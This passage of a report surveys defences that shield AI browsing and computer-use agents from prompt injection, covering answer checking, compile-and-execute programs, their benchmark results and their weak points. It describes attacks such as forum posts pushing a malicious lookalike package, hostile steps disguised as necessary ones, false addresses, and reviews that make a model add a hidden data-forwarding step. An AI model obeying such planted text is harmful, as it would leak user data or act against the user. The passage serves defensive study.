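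The check on answers works as follows. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a Python package for printing coloured text, which people are discussing in a forum thread:

1. The quarantined model reads the thread and extracts a package name. The planning model can refer to this name but can't see it.
2. Without seeing the name, the planning model works out what to expect from a trusted source. Here its own knowledge is enough, and it expects "termcolor".
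3. Ordinary software compares the two. If they match, the planning model can see the name and use it. If the thread recommended a malicious lookalike, the check fails.

An attacker can make a check fail but can't get a value they chose through it unless they can also influence the trusted source. Trusted sources include the user's request, a contact book, official documentation and curated package lists. The agent can also pass an unchecked answer to the user, as long as the agent doesn't act on that answer. Before starting, SA-CUA rejects requests that are too vague to check, such as "follow the instructions on screen", and asks the user to be more specific.

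Neither SA-CUA nor CaMeL-CUA, an earlier system that writes its whole plan before looking at the screen, fell for any attack in the tests. They differed in how much work they could still do. These are the results with GPT-5.6-Luna:

| Test | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Tasks completed with no defence | Tasks completed by CaMeL-CUA | Tasks completed by SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 tasks adapted from WASP | 7% | 98% | 74% | 100% |
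| 65 tasks with the attack disguised as a necessary step | 38% | 98% | 28% | 82% |
| 78 tasks with a false value, such as a lookalike address | 38% | 60% | 29% | 69% |
| 36 desktop tasks, no attack | – | 58% | 8% | 39% |
| 99 of the tasks built to test UCM, no attack | – | 92% | 19% | 49% |

On the false-value tasks, SA-CUA did better than the undefended agent because accepting the attacker's value usually made the user's task impossible. It still failed 31% of these tasks, though without doing harm. These results don't prove that limiting an answer's type is inadequate, because CaMeL-CUA also relies on typed answers and resisted every false value, though often by failing to finish the task. Seip and colleagues also didn't test UCM against these attacks.

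The last two rows show the drawbacks of the checks when nobody is attacking. Many tasks depend on something that only a stranger can supply. For example, the seller's description may be the only evidence that a laptop meets the user's condition, in which case SA-CUA can't buy it without breaking its own rules. SA-CUA also used 4.2 times as many tokens as the undefended agent on successful tasks, even with caching, which reuses text the model has already processed. It protects only against manipulation, so the agent could still reveal something private in a public post by mistake.

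### Writing the program before reading the page

Piet and colleagues argue that most web tasks don't need a model to choose actions while looking at a page. In their design, called compile-and-execute, a model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any of the site's content, and ordinary software then runs it. For the headphones under $200, the program might search the shop, drop everything over the limit, sort the rest by average rating and add the first pair to the cart. No model reads the reviews, so instructions in them have no effect. But false ratings could still change which pair comes first.

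Some tasks, such as summarising reviews, require a model to interpret text. For these, the program can call a quarantined model, which returns a value but can't add steps to the program. A hostile review might distort the summary, but it couldn't make the program buy anything.

Piet and colleagues reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses copies of common kinds of website. They judged that 699 (81%) need no model once the program is running, and that the other 161 need one only to process text. The share that needs no model ranges from 9% on Wikipedia to 91% on GitLab. None of the tasks requires the agent to change its plan after reading a page. This may be due as much to the benchmark's choice of tasks as to the web itself, since people do ask for things like "read my emails and complete all the action items", which this design can't handle safely.

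These figures come from people labelling tasks by hand, not from running an agent. They also apply only if every site offers a complete and trustworthy set of functions for programs to call, which real sites rarely do. The forum software in WebArena has 16 such functions, enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. GitLab has hundreds, but some tasks still require its web pages.

An agent's developer can write the missing functions by automating clicks on the site, but these functions may break whenever the site changes. They can also bring back the original problem. If a model explores a live site to write a function for fetching reviews, it may read a hostile review. That review could cause the model to add a hidden step that forwards data to the attacker, and every later task that uses the function would run that step. Piet and colleagues therefore want people to write these functions by hand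 or check them before use.

A fixed program also handles unexpected situations poorly. If the user types "furnture", the program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would notice the mistake and try again. Piet and colleagues suggest reporting the error to the user or writing a new program without showing the model any page content. The agent could also switch to ordinary browsing, but only with the user's consent and fewer permissions.

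### If the owner is dishonest or a label is wrong

All these systems trust the site's operator to some degree, and most also depend on correct labels or functions.

| Defence | If the owner is dishonest | If a label or function is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| UCM | The agent reads the owner's hostile text in full | The agent reads any region that the labels missed |
| SA-CUA | The planning model reads the owner's hostile text, if the user has listed the site as trusted | A rule that covers too much exposes hostile text, but a missing rule only hides useful text |
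| Prismata | The agent treats the owner's hostile text as part of the site | The error affects only buttons and links inside the mislabelled part of the page |
| Compile-and-execute | The program gains no new steps, but the site's functions may do something other than what they promise | A poisoned function affects every task that uses it |

Compile-and-execute protects best against a dishonest owner, because the owner's text can't change the program. A dishonest shop can still return false prices or charge for something the user didn't order, but a spending limit enforced outside the site would cap the loss.

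Wrong labels are probably the more common danger on large, reputable sites, where a redesign can introduce a new kind of comment box that no selector covers. The agent then has only its training and any detector to protect it from what strangers write there. In UCM's test with one wrong label, only 6% of the attacks succeeded. The researchers think this may be because the agent's instructions still included a warning about hostile text.
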